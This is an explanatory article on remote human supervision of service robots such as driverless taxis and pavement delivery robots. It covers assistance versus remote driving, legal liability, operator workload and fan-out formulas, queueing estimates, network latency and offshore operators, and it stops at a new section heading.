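# Remote human supervision of service robots: operator workload, liability and claims of supervision

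## Remote supervision and the liability questions it raises

In remote human supervision of service robots, people at a distance watch, help or sometimes steer machines that otherwise run on their own software. A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production, such as carrying parcels, stocking shop shelves, folding laundry or driving passengers. Driverless taxis count as service robots because they do this kind of work and rely on remote staff much as a delivery robot stuck at a kerb does. Companies and officials have disclosed more about these taxis than about any other service robot.

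A driverless taxi might find a digger blocking its lane, with temporary lines sprayed by workers leading around it over the shoulder, where the taxi is normally programmed not to drive. The taxi stops, and its software sends a request to an operations centre. A person there checks the camera images and sends confirmation that traffic may use the shoulder. The taxi then drives around the digger. This example is adapted from one by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, described in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

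### What happens to a request

A request begins with a trigger, a condition under which the developer has programmed the software to call a human. *Smart Choices* (2023), by the driverless-taxi developer Motional, gives two examples, a covered sensor and a situation where the only way forward would break a traffic rule. In Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, McNamara (2026) says that the company's taxis also send requests in ambiguous scenes where the software could proceed without help, and that the software usually resolves the ambiguity before anyone replies.

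Next, dispatching software assigns the request to a remote operator. Waymo's software picks an available agent who is trained and certified for that type of request, and the agent returns to a common pool afterwards. The operator therefore starts without having seen the last few minutes of the trip.

The screen has to make up for the remote operator's absence from the scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live pictures from the exterior cameras, a rewind function, and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected around the car. The three-dimensional view is useful because the operator can compare it with the camera pictures.

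An operator might tell the software which lane a row of cones closes, approve a path it has proposed, or draw a new one. The software then checks the operator's input against the current scene before the taxi moves. Drawing a path takes seconds, and Motional points out that a pedestrian may step off the kerb in that time. If that happens, the taxi stays put and the operator and software work out another plan. When no plan works, the company sends someone to fetch the taxi.

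### Driving, assisting and watching

The taxi's operator provided remote assistance at the digger, supplying information while the software drove. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016, defines remote assistance as "event-driven" information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip. The remote assistant can suggest a path over the shoulder, but the automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle, still steers, chooses the speed and brakes for a worker who steps out.

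With remote driving, by contrast, a person at a desk with a wheel and pedals would watch the road by video link, steer the taxi over the shoulder past the same digger, brake for the worker, and then hand the driving back to the software. SAE International defines remote driving as real-time performance of part or all of the "dynamic driving task", its term for steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it. The remote driver may overrule the software.

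In remote monitoring, a person watches one or more robots and is expected to notice trouble without being asked. If a digger blocks a driverless taxi's path, the monitor should spot it on the screen, perhaps before the taxi requests help, and raise the alarm, but cannot steer the taxi around it. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because it does not affect the vehicle's motion and anyone who drives or assists remotely has to do some of it anyway. That makes sense for engineers, but the separate category is worth keeping for liability because a monitor can fail by doing nothing, while an assistant who never received a request usually has not failed in their duties.

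Real systems blur these categories. Shi and colleagues also discuss "remote intervention", in which an operator orders a safe stop or releases a halted vehicle without steering it. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four versions of remote assistance from earlier research: correcting what the software perceives, planning a path jointly with it, placing waypoints for it to follow, and setting out a full trajectory. In the last version, the human makes most of the decisions a driver would make, though the software still turns the wheel. In a letter to driverless-vehicle companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that in practice the difference between operating a car and giving its software specific directives "can be difficult to discern".

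Shi and colleagues try to define the boundary more precisely by looking at how the vehicle's software processes what the control centre sends. Hans and Walter describe the simplest case of assistance, in which the operator's input replaces part of the vehicle's perception and the rest of the driving software runs as before.

Whether remote driving or remote assistance suits roadworks better is disputed. Hans and Walter favour remote driving because a remote driver can take over before the vehicle reaches the obstruction, while assistance can begin only after the vehicle has stopped, possibly in the way of other traffic. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. Motional's letter to the senator also describes some assistance at very low speed, so a full stop is not always necessary. Hans and Walter acknowledge that remote driving has the drawback of needing a good, steady network connection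 throughout.

### Is assistance a safety job?

AVSC's *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) builds on the SAE definition. It describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle", and sets out a process for collecting vehicle data, defining triggers and responding to them. It distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, monitoring, dispatching and customer support.

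It also treats assistance as not safety-critical. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that under the best practice the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation". Assistants improve availability by helping stuck vehicles move again. In Koopman's view, frequent requests are therefore a cost problem, and the real danger is a vehicle that keeps driving in a situation it can't interpret correctly when it should have requested help. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly but more narrowly excludes "immediate safety critical interventions" from assistance.

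A remote assistant can lead a vehicle into a mistake even when nobody has to react immediately. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to drive over it. The software stopped because it could not tell what the object was, so it has no independent way to check the assistant's answer on that point. If the bag has a brick in it, the vehicle will act on the assistant's mistake. Software can catch an operator who sends the vehicle towards a cyclist that its sensors detect, but it is much less likely to catch one who misreads a sign or misunderstands a police officer's gesture.

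*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) raises a related objection to SAE International's phrase "a situation it cannot manage." The paper argues that a vehicle truly unable to manage a situation may already be exposing people to unreasonable risk before any advice arrives. Markey's office faulted the 2023 best practice for not identifying the safety risks that remote assistance could itself introduce. AVSC (2026) has since published a companion document, *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*.

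### The minimal risk condition

The industry responds to worries about unmanageable situations by saying that the vehicle can always stop. SAE International calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot, but stopping in its lane can also qualify.

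SAE International's standard defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, the software drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the level that driverless taxis aim for, the software must be able to reach that state without human help, within the places and conditions it was designed for. SAE classifies a system that relies even occasionally on a remote person for this fallback as Level 3.

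A fairly good test of how much a driverless service depends on its remote staff is what happens if nobody answers. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), if no specialist responds, one company's driverless truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

"Minimal" risk is only low compared with the alternatives, though. Another car can still run into a taxi that has stopped in a live lane, and the taxi can hold up an ambulance. A safe stop may be harder to define for other robots. A two-legged robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors, and one that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still dangerous.

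### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the operator at the digger was wrong. The shoulder had an open trench that the sensors missed, and the passenger broke a wrist when the taxi dropped into it. Several branches of law could apply, and their details differ between countries.

To prove negligence, the passenger would have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in that job would have been, and so caused the injury. The outcome would depend heavily on what the screen showed and how much time the operator had to look at it. The company might itself be negligent, for instance if it trained operators badly or gave them too many vehicles to supervise.

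The passenger would seldom want to collect from the operator personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, and some remote operators work for outside vendors, so the passenger may first have to establish whose employee the operator was. The employer is also not liable under this rule if the operator wasn't negligent, as would be the case if no careful person could have seen the trench on that screen.

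Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by defects in how it built or designed its product, or in the warnings it gave. The passenger could argue that the software should have detected the trench unaided, or that the operator's display hid it. The manufacturer could reply that the product worked as designed and a human gave it a wrong answer. In many places the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable and safer alternative existed, which brings back some of the argument about carelessness.

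Some countries, including Germany, spare the injured person most of this difficulty by imposing strict liability (liability without fault) on a vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or firm that runs it on its own account. The taxi company would have to compensate the passenger, usually up to a legal limit, whether the operator or the software had failed. The company, its insurer and the manufacturer may then resume the dispute over fault. This kind of liability applies to motor vehicles, so it does not help someone injured by a home robot.

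A company can be liable for misleading statements about a robot even if there has been no crash. If it sells the robot as autonomous while its staff steer it remotely, it may break consumer-protection or advertising law. If it tells investors the same thing, it may break securities law. It also risks separate penalties if it omits the operator's role from a report to a safety regulator.

### "Supervised" and "autonomous"

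The words companies most often attach to these machines, "supervise" and "autonomous", both bear on who takes the blame. SAE International reserves "supervise" for a driver who watches and corrects a Level 1 or 2 feature, such as adaptive cruise control. It advises against "autonomous" because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

Calling a machine supervised implies that somebody had the job of catching its mistakes. When the larger system fails, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts her analysis of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, which left the pilots as the only component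 that could have failed. Similarly, in the trench case, if the taxi's software checked the operator's answer exactly as its designers intended, the answer looks like the only error.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) names the offshore remote operator among the people at risk. It adds a legal counterpart to this moral risk, the "liability sink", which arises because the nearest human is often the easiest to sue. For remote operators, the legal risk seems weaker than the moral one, because few claimants would sue an hourly worker overseas when they could sue the company. However, vicarious liability does not protect that worker from dismissal or prosecution.

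Calling a system "autonomous" has the opposite effect. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the company's agents do not continuously watch the cars and that the software can use or reject their suggestions. This answers people who suspect Waymo of employing hidden drivers, but it could prove expensive in a lawsuit, because a company that has described its software as the only driver will struggle to blame the person who gave the advice.

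Public opinion about who is responsible only partly follows a system's automation label. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In one, people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicle automation increased, partly because the humans seemed less able to control the outcome. In another, participants put more responsibility on manufacturers and government when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. Yet people have also held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected them to foresee the harm. These findings might suggest how a jury would feel, but they do not establish what the law requires.

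A company's choice of label does not settle who is liable. SAE International notes that its levels reflect the manufacturer's design intent, which no test can fully verify, and that the roles it defines are technical, not legal. The central questions in each case are therefore how much supervision the human could give and whether responsibility for the harm falls on the party that could have prevented it. To answer them, a court would need to know whether the operator's job was to watch the robot or only to reply to its requests, what the operator's screen showed, and how many other robots were waiting for an answer.

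## How many robots one person can supervise, and how much delay matters

A court that asks how many robots were waiting for an operator's answer will also want to know how many the operator could have handled. Researchers have studied this question since the early 2000s, first with simulated search robots and military drones and later with road vehicles. They measure fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can operate effectively.

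### The fan-out formula

The basic formula needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to get it working properly again, which is roughly what an operations centre would call handling time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. Each cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator spends IT of that on the robot, so the share is IT / (NT + IT). Dividing one person's whole attention by this share gives the fan-out (FO):

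FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. Its fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11, because while it works, the operator can spend a minute on each of ten other robots and return to the first just as it stops. The driver of a remotely driven car can't look away for more than a moment, so the neglect time (NT) is close to zero and the fan-out is about 1.

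A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. A cleverer robot might run for a long time on one set of elaborate instructions, but the operator gains nothing if those instructions take just as long to write.

Eleven is a ceiling for robots that take turns. In practice two of them will sometimes get stuck at once, and one will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT) to the formula:

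FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

One minute of waiting per interaction brings the delivery robots down from 11 to 10/2 + 1 = 6.

This correction is more a penalty for waiting than an exact account of the operator's time. A robot waiting in a queue uses none of that time, because the operator is busy with another robot whose interaction time the formula already includes. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

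At the lower figure of six robots, with each spending ten minutes working, one waiting and one getting help, the operator is busy half the time. With eleven robots in perfect rotation, the operator is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the delivery robots never had to wait, seven would keep the operator busy 64% of the time and eight 73%, so a 70% limit would allow seven robots.

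### Testing the formula

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. At first, some of the students they paid to take part made little effort, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people competed at a time, each using 18 simulated robots to search a maze for ten targets.

The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and participants kept an average of 1.46 of them active. The average was 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a way around them. In a second race, with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.09. In a third race, the researchers restored the obstacles but lowered the screen resolution, so participants had to scroll to see the whole maze. Their average with the planning robots fell to 3.97.

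Fan-out therefore depends heavily on things the operator doesn't choose, such as the robot's abilities, its surroundings and the display. A ratio of robots to operators that works on quiet suburban streets may be too high in a city centre, even with the same staff and software.

Olsen and Wood also had trouble measuring neglect time. They first timed how long robots left alone ran before getting stuck, but these times were much longer than those they saw in actual use. People stepped in early, either because they could see a dead end ahead or because they didn't trust the robot to sort out a small problem. The simulated robots never crashed, and the researchers expected people to trust real ones less.

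*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested whether the formulas could predict the best number of robots for one person to supervise. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which fetched objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying the object on camera. After eight minutes, the simulated maze exploded and destroyed any robot still inside.

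The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. But people lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot mattered compared with an extra object. For a taxi company, losing a robot could correspond to a crash or a blocked ambulance, which would favour the smaller number.

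None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried, including both formulas above, was consistently accurate. The basic formula's prediction rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session that supplied the data. People supervising two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which shortened neglect periods, while people supervising eight let each robot run until it reached its goal. The version with wait times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low.

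Neglect time depends partly on how busy the operator is, so a company that measures it in a small pilot can't assume it will stay the same with five times as many robots. The participants also got worse at choosing which robot to help next as the number of robots grew.

Other simulated search tasks have allowed somewhat larger teams. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), by Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, performance improved when people went from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout.

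### Noticing trouble

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the waiting happened because people didn't notice that anything was wrong. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated, highly automated military drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

Once participants had selected a drone that needed help, they took an average of 82 seconds to give it a solution. A drone queued behind another waited 35 seconds on average. But when a participant had not realised a drone needed attention, the average delay was 264 seconds. These lapses accounted for 63% of waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

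Taking all the waiting into account reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the display gave. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Users of another version, which recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods, became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the displays is much less certain than the general finding about lapses.

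Cummings and Mitchell note that too little work can also cause lapses, because people become bored and complacent and lose track of the situation. In their own experiment lapses grew with the workload, so boredom was probably not the main problem, but it could easily affect someone watching thirty reliable taxis on a quiet night. *What is worse than a back seat driver* reports that some commercial proposals would have one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. It argues that the remote job differs fundamentally from that of a standby driver in the car, because remote staff have to divide their attention and work with a delayed and less reliable view.

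These findings apply most directly to remote monitoring. In remote assistance, the software sends a request for help, which removes most of what was the largest delay in the drone experiment. If the software fails to detect that it needs help, however, there may be no operator watching the robot to notice the problem.

This difference also matters for judging negligence. If trained people competing for a prize can overlook a drone for four minutes, a monitor who overlooks a taxi for one minute has not obviously been careless. The company that decided how many taxis to assign to that monitor may be more at fault.

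### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

An operator who receives a request still has to work out what is going on. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling or learning its situation, solving the problem, and entering the command. With several robots, entering the command was a small part of the interaction time.

Pooled operators, such as Waymo's, don't have to choose which robot to help, but they probably take longer to understand the situation because they haven't been following the car. An operator assigned six robots has some memory of what each was doing.

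Researchers have found this step hard to time. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks when a participant selected a drone, but not when the participant understood its problem. They therefore measured a combined time, and said it was unclear how much of it came from switching between drones.

Cummings and others, cited in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), concluded that it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. On that view, a remote takeover is reasonable only when the vehicle is travelling below 10 mph or has already pulled over.

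Colley and colleagues then tested remote assistance at simulated roadworks. Their 23 participants, all aged 18 to 28 and new to remote control, had two minutes to guide one to four vehicles through the site. All the requests arrived at once. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed waypoints, or picked a path suggested by the software.

When operators had more requests at once, they left more of them unfinished, and stopped vehicles went longer without attention. On a 20-point workload scale, the average rating rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. The software could present up to seven requests at once, but the researchers had found in pilot tests that four were already very demanding.

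How participants guided the vehicles mattered about as much as how many vehicles they supervised. Average workload was 6.1 when participants picked a suggested path, 8.0 when they placed waypoints and 9.7 when they drew the path themselves. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs to get one vehicle through by picking paths, seven by placing waypoints and ten by drawing. Participants also left the most requests unfinished when drawing, especially with four vehicles.

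However, suggested paths help only if the software can find a usable one. In the earlier example, the software could suggest passing the digger on the shoulder and let the operator approve it. In a harder case, where temporary lines confused the software completely, the operator might have to draw the path, which would take longer.

The participants barely looked at the list of waiting requests, and one suggested that the main view should switch automatically to the most urgent case. Crandall and Cummings also found that people get worse at choosing the right robot as robot teams grow. Together, these findings are a fairly good argument for letting software decide which robot gets help next. Real services with a dispatcher may therefore do better than the experiment suggests, since each operator only needs to open one request at a time.

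Remote operators also lack the sounds and movements that would alert someone in the vehicle. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment at Cranfield University in which 18 people watched for hazards while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where the hazard was. In one scenario, eight vehicles surrounded a car, and in the other, 14 drones at three heights surrounded another drone. The participants only observed and reported, so the task resembled remote monitoring without the work of deciding what the vehicle should do.

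### A shared pool of operators

Fan-out describes one person with a fixed set of robots. A large taxi service works more like a call centre, where any qualified operator can take the next request. The most useful figure is then utilisation, the share of on-duty time that operators spend handling requests:

utilisation = requests per hour × handling time in hours / operators on duty

Waymo has published some of the figures needed for this calculation. In the company's letter of February 2026, McNamara reports that its vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week and that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty. That averages about 23,800 miles of driving per hour over the whole week. Waymo withheld the request rate as confidential and gave no average handling time, so the table below assumes 20 seconds of an agent's time per request and tries different request rates, all chosen for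 illustration.

| Assumed request rate | Requests per hour | Agents busy on average | Utilisation of 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 5 miles | 4,762 | 26 | 38% |
| One every 2 miles | 11,905 | 66 | 94% |
| One every 5 miles, during a threefold surge | 14,286 | 79 | 113% |

If each request takes 20 seconds, 70 agents can handle 12,600 requests an hour, or one every 1.9 miles. The pool therefore has plenty of spare capacity at one request every 5 miles, but almost none at one every 2 miles. If each request took a minute, the agents would reach their limit at one every 5.7 miles. Readers can therefore infer little about the undisclosed request rate from the published staffing figure unless they also know the handling time.

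The true workload could be higher or lower than these examples suggest. The many requests that Waymo's software resolves before an agent answers may take little or none of an agent's time. Agents' tasks also vary greatly in length, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents are certified only for certain types of request, so difficult requests could queue while agents who handle simple ones sit idle.

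The pool calculation agrees with the fan-out formula. If Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars shared the driving equally and each sent one request every 5 miles, each would go about 38 minutes between requests. With 20 seconds of help each time, the fan-out would be about 114 cars. This is far above the four to six robots in Crandall and Cummings's maze because the assumed neglect time is much longer than the interaction time, not because taxi staff are better at dividing their attention.

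Sharing operators also shortens the wait, because in a large pool somebody is nearly always about to finish. Suppose requests arrive independently and at random, and handling times vary around 20 seconds as standard queueing theory assumes. In a pool of 70 agents at 94% utilisation, about half of the requests would wait, but the average wait across all requests would be only about three seconds. With a single operator who was equally busy, it would be nearly six minutes.

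High utilisation is still hard on the agents, who would get hardly any pause between requests. The older research on individual operators suggests that the agents' work would already be suffering at 94%, which a company might miss if it looked only at waiting times. That research mostly concerned people managing several machines at once, so the 70% mark may not apply exactly to people answering one request at a time.

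Requests don't always arrive independently, though. A storm, a power cut or a faulty software update can make hundreds of vehicles request help. In the threefold surge, the backlog of unanswered requests would grow by almost 1,700 an hour. After half an hour, about 840 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait four minutes for an agent. The wait would be longer if the surge also made each request harder to resolve. A backlog of this kind formed during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

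Weekly averages hide both these peaks and ordinary ones, such as the rise in taxi trips on a Friday evening. If mileage doubled at a busy time and the number of agents stayed at 70, utilisation in the first example would rise from 38% to 76%. Waymo says it uses request data by city and time of day to plan staffing, which should help with predictable peaks but not with a sudden power cut.

Much larger fleets could also have too few remote operators in an emergency. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used queueing theory to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares that estimate, 19,072 operators, with an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles needed remote drivers at once, or almost eight vehicles per operator.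 Because a remote driver can steer only one vehicle at a time, most of the vehicles would have to wait where they had stopped.

The same arithmetic applies to other robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person overseeing ten robots as they learned tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate multiplies the results for a single robot by ten, and the paper warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Delay matters less for a robot at a workbench, which can usually pause until someone is free, than for a taxi stopped in a traffic lane, which causes problems for other road users while it waits.

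### Latency, queueing and thinking time

An operator's answer can arrive late because the signal takes time to travel, no operator is free, or the operator needs time to think. Latency is only the signal's travel time, which McNamara separates from the time needed to assign, review and answer a request. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 to 250 milliseconds, while the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

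A car travelling at 25 mph covers 11.2 metres a second, so it moves 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, more than half its own length. The distance is speed multiplied by delay:

| Delay | At 10 mph | At 25 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 250 milliseconds | 1.1 m | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
| 500 milliseconds | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |
| 750 milliseconds | 3.4 m | 8.4 m | 21.8 m |
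| 20 seconds | 89 m | 224 m | 581 m |

A remote driver faces latency in both directions. The video shows the road as it was a moment ago, and the steering or braking command takes time to get back to the car. With 250 milliseconds of delay each way, a car at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres between an event on the road and the car's response, even if the driver reacts instantly.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A vehicle moving at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres in that time. The figure is a useful warning, but newer work suggests that no single number can separate safe connections from unsafe ones.

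Variation in delay matters as well as its length. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarises earlier findings that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A driver can learn to turn the wheel slightly early if the delay is always the same, but if it keeps changing, the same correction may come too soon on one bend and too late on the next. Mobile networks often have variable delays, so some delays can be long enough to cause trouble even when the average is low.

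The vehicle itself can add to the delay. In a road test over a 5G mobile network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the car's response during about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and steering system was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). They based this on the short test rather than on raising the speed until something went wrong, but the limit is close to the 10 mph that Cummings and others had proposed for remote takeovers.

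Performance may also get worse faster than the delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports this pattern for software that kept a vehicle in its lane using delayed camera images. The result can't establish how much delay is safe for human operators, who anticipate bends and adapt to delay in ways this software may not. It does suggest that even if a connection works well with a delay of 100 milliseconds, doubling the delay could much more than double the loss in performance.

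Latency is one of several difficulties for remote drivers on real roads. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. It recommends better training and better ways to handle latency and the loss of physical feedback, since a remote driver has to judge from a screen what someone in the car would feel. Each remote driver had only one car, so limiting the number of cars per driver doesn't by itself make remote control safe.

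### Why the same delay matters less for assistance

When video reaches a remote driver late, the driver's corrections are late too, and the driver may then overcorrect. If the taxi at the digger is getting remote assistance rather than being driven remotely, its own software brakes when a worker steps out, so a 250-millisecond connection delay doesn't slow its reaction.

Olsen and Goodrich connected delay to fan-out by noticing that a robot waiting for a delayed signal is in much the same position as one whose operator is ignoring it. A robot with a long neglect time can therefore tolerate both a slow connection and a busy operator, but a remotely driven car can't tolerate either.

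Delay can still matter for assistance when the software has no way to check the answer. If an assistant reads a police officer's gesture and the officer then changes the signal, the taxi may act on the old one. But 250 milliseconds of latency is a very small part of the delay if the assistant has spent 20 seconds studying the scene, and an even smaller part if the request first waited four minutes in a queue. Markey's office says that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Because a limit on latency alone would miss most of the delay, a more useful rule would cover the whole time from the picture the assistant relied on to the taxi's movement, and would require the taxi to discard answers that are too old.

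## Delivery and shop robots supervised from other countries

A company can hire remote operators abroad if its robots can wait a little for help. The difference in wages is large, and distance itself adds little delay. Light in optical fibre covers the 3,000 kilometres between Manila and Tokyo in about 15 milliseconds. Pavement delivery companies and a Japanese maker of shop robots have hired operators abroad.

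### Kiwibot's pilots in Colombia

Kiwi Campus, a start-up with Colombian founders, used small wheeled robots called Kiwibots to deliver meals around the University of California, Berkeley. Moss (2018), in *Kiwi Campus, a Colombian-Californian Startup, Is Rolling Out Autonomous Food Delivery*, called the robots autonomous and mentioned operators in Bogotá who monitored them and sorted out problems.

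Employees in Medellín at first guided each delivery robot's entire path by remote control, and later set and adjusted waypoints for it to follow, according to *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It*, an archived news article on News Sniffer. They earned $2 an hour, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited in The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*.

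According to a blog post on Panix, a weaker source, the robots received an order every 5 or 10 seconds and had a top speed of 2.4 km/h. At top speed, a robot would have travelled three to seven metres on each order. If an order took three seconds to give, one person could have kept at most three robots moving. The company called this arrangement "parallel autonomy". Placing waypoints counts as remote assistance, but placing one every few metres is close to driving.

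### Who handles the crossing

Crossing a road is usually the riskiest part of a delivery. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) describes pilots at Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, who watch the camera feeds and take control at busy intersections and construction zones. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, had earlier told Auto Futures that a company doesn't need to wait for full self-driving to offer a useful service.

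Rash later told Asplund, in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, that Coco's software reassigns operators to other orders, even in other countries, whenever they have spare time. Remote operators account for most of the cost of each extra trip. Rash wants each operator to handle ten robots, but he says this will take better software, so the figure is not evidence of current staffing. He said the product would be unusable if one stalled robot delayed the other orders by five minutes.

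That target is demanding. If each rescue takes five minutes, an operator looking after ten robots would stay below the 70% workload at which performance suffered in the older experiments only if each robot ran for more than an hour between rescues. Restaurant deliveries often take less than an hour, so most would have to finish without help.

In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) announced its new Coco 2 robot as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". The company had completed more than 500,000 deliveries by then, most of which presumably involved some human guidance, even though Coco was already describing its service as autonomous. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026) reports that human workers still help to track congested areas. Coco published no new staffing ratio with the announcement.

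Starship Technologies has a larger fleet and makes a stronger claim about autonomy. Its *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports 10 million deliveries, more than 3,000 robots and about 200 million road crossings, or roughly 20 crossings per delivery. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* adds that the robots make over 125,000 crossings a day at Level 4 "without active human supervision".

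Starship Technologies says on its website that it still employs remote operators, who can take control when a robot needs help. This is compatible with calling the robots Level 4 if they normally cross streets on their own and request help when they get stuck. A Level 4 robot may still need frequent help to finish its trips. Starship borrowed the term from SAE International, which wrote its levels for motor vehicles on roads.

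If a person watched every one of those crossings for 30 seconds, Starship would need about 1,040 hours of work a day, or 130 eight-hour shifts. If only one crossing in a hundred needed the same attention, the work would take little more than ten hours a day. An outsider can't tell from the delivery total which figure is closer to the truth without also knowing the share of crossings in which a person steps in.

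The same figure is missing for Serve Robotics, which reported having 2,000 robots in 20 American cities at the end of 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2026). BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* criticizes the company for disclosing neither its intervention rate nor how much its robots drive, which is needed to judge its incidents.

Serve Robotics listed errors by human supervisors among its risks in its annual report for 2024, reproduced by CapEdge. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company warned investors that incidents arising from human supervision could injure people and lead to claims its insurance would not cover. Serve thus admits that the job can affect safety, which the driverless-taxi industry plays down in its best practice for remote assistance. The warnings aren't evidence of accidents, since companies list many risks that never materialise.

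Serve also has a financial reason to have each supervisor oversee more robots. In the first quarter of 2026, it had $3.0 million in revenue and $12.0 million in direct costs.

### What the delivery-robot laws require

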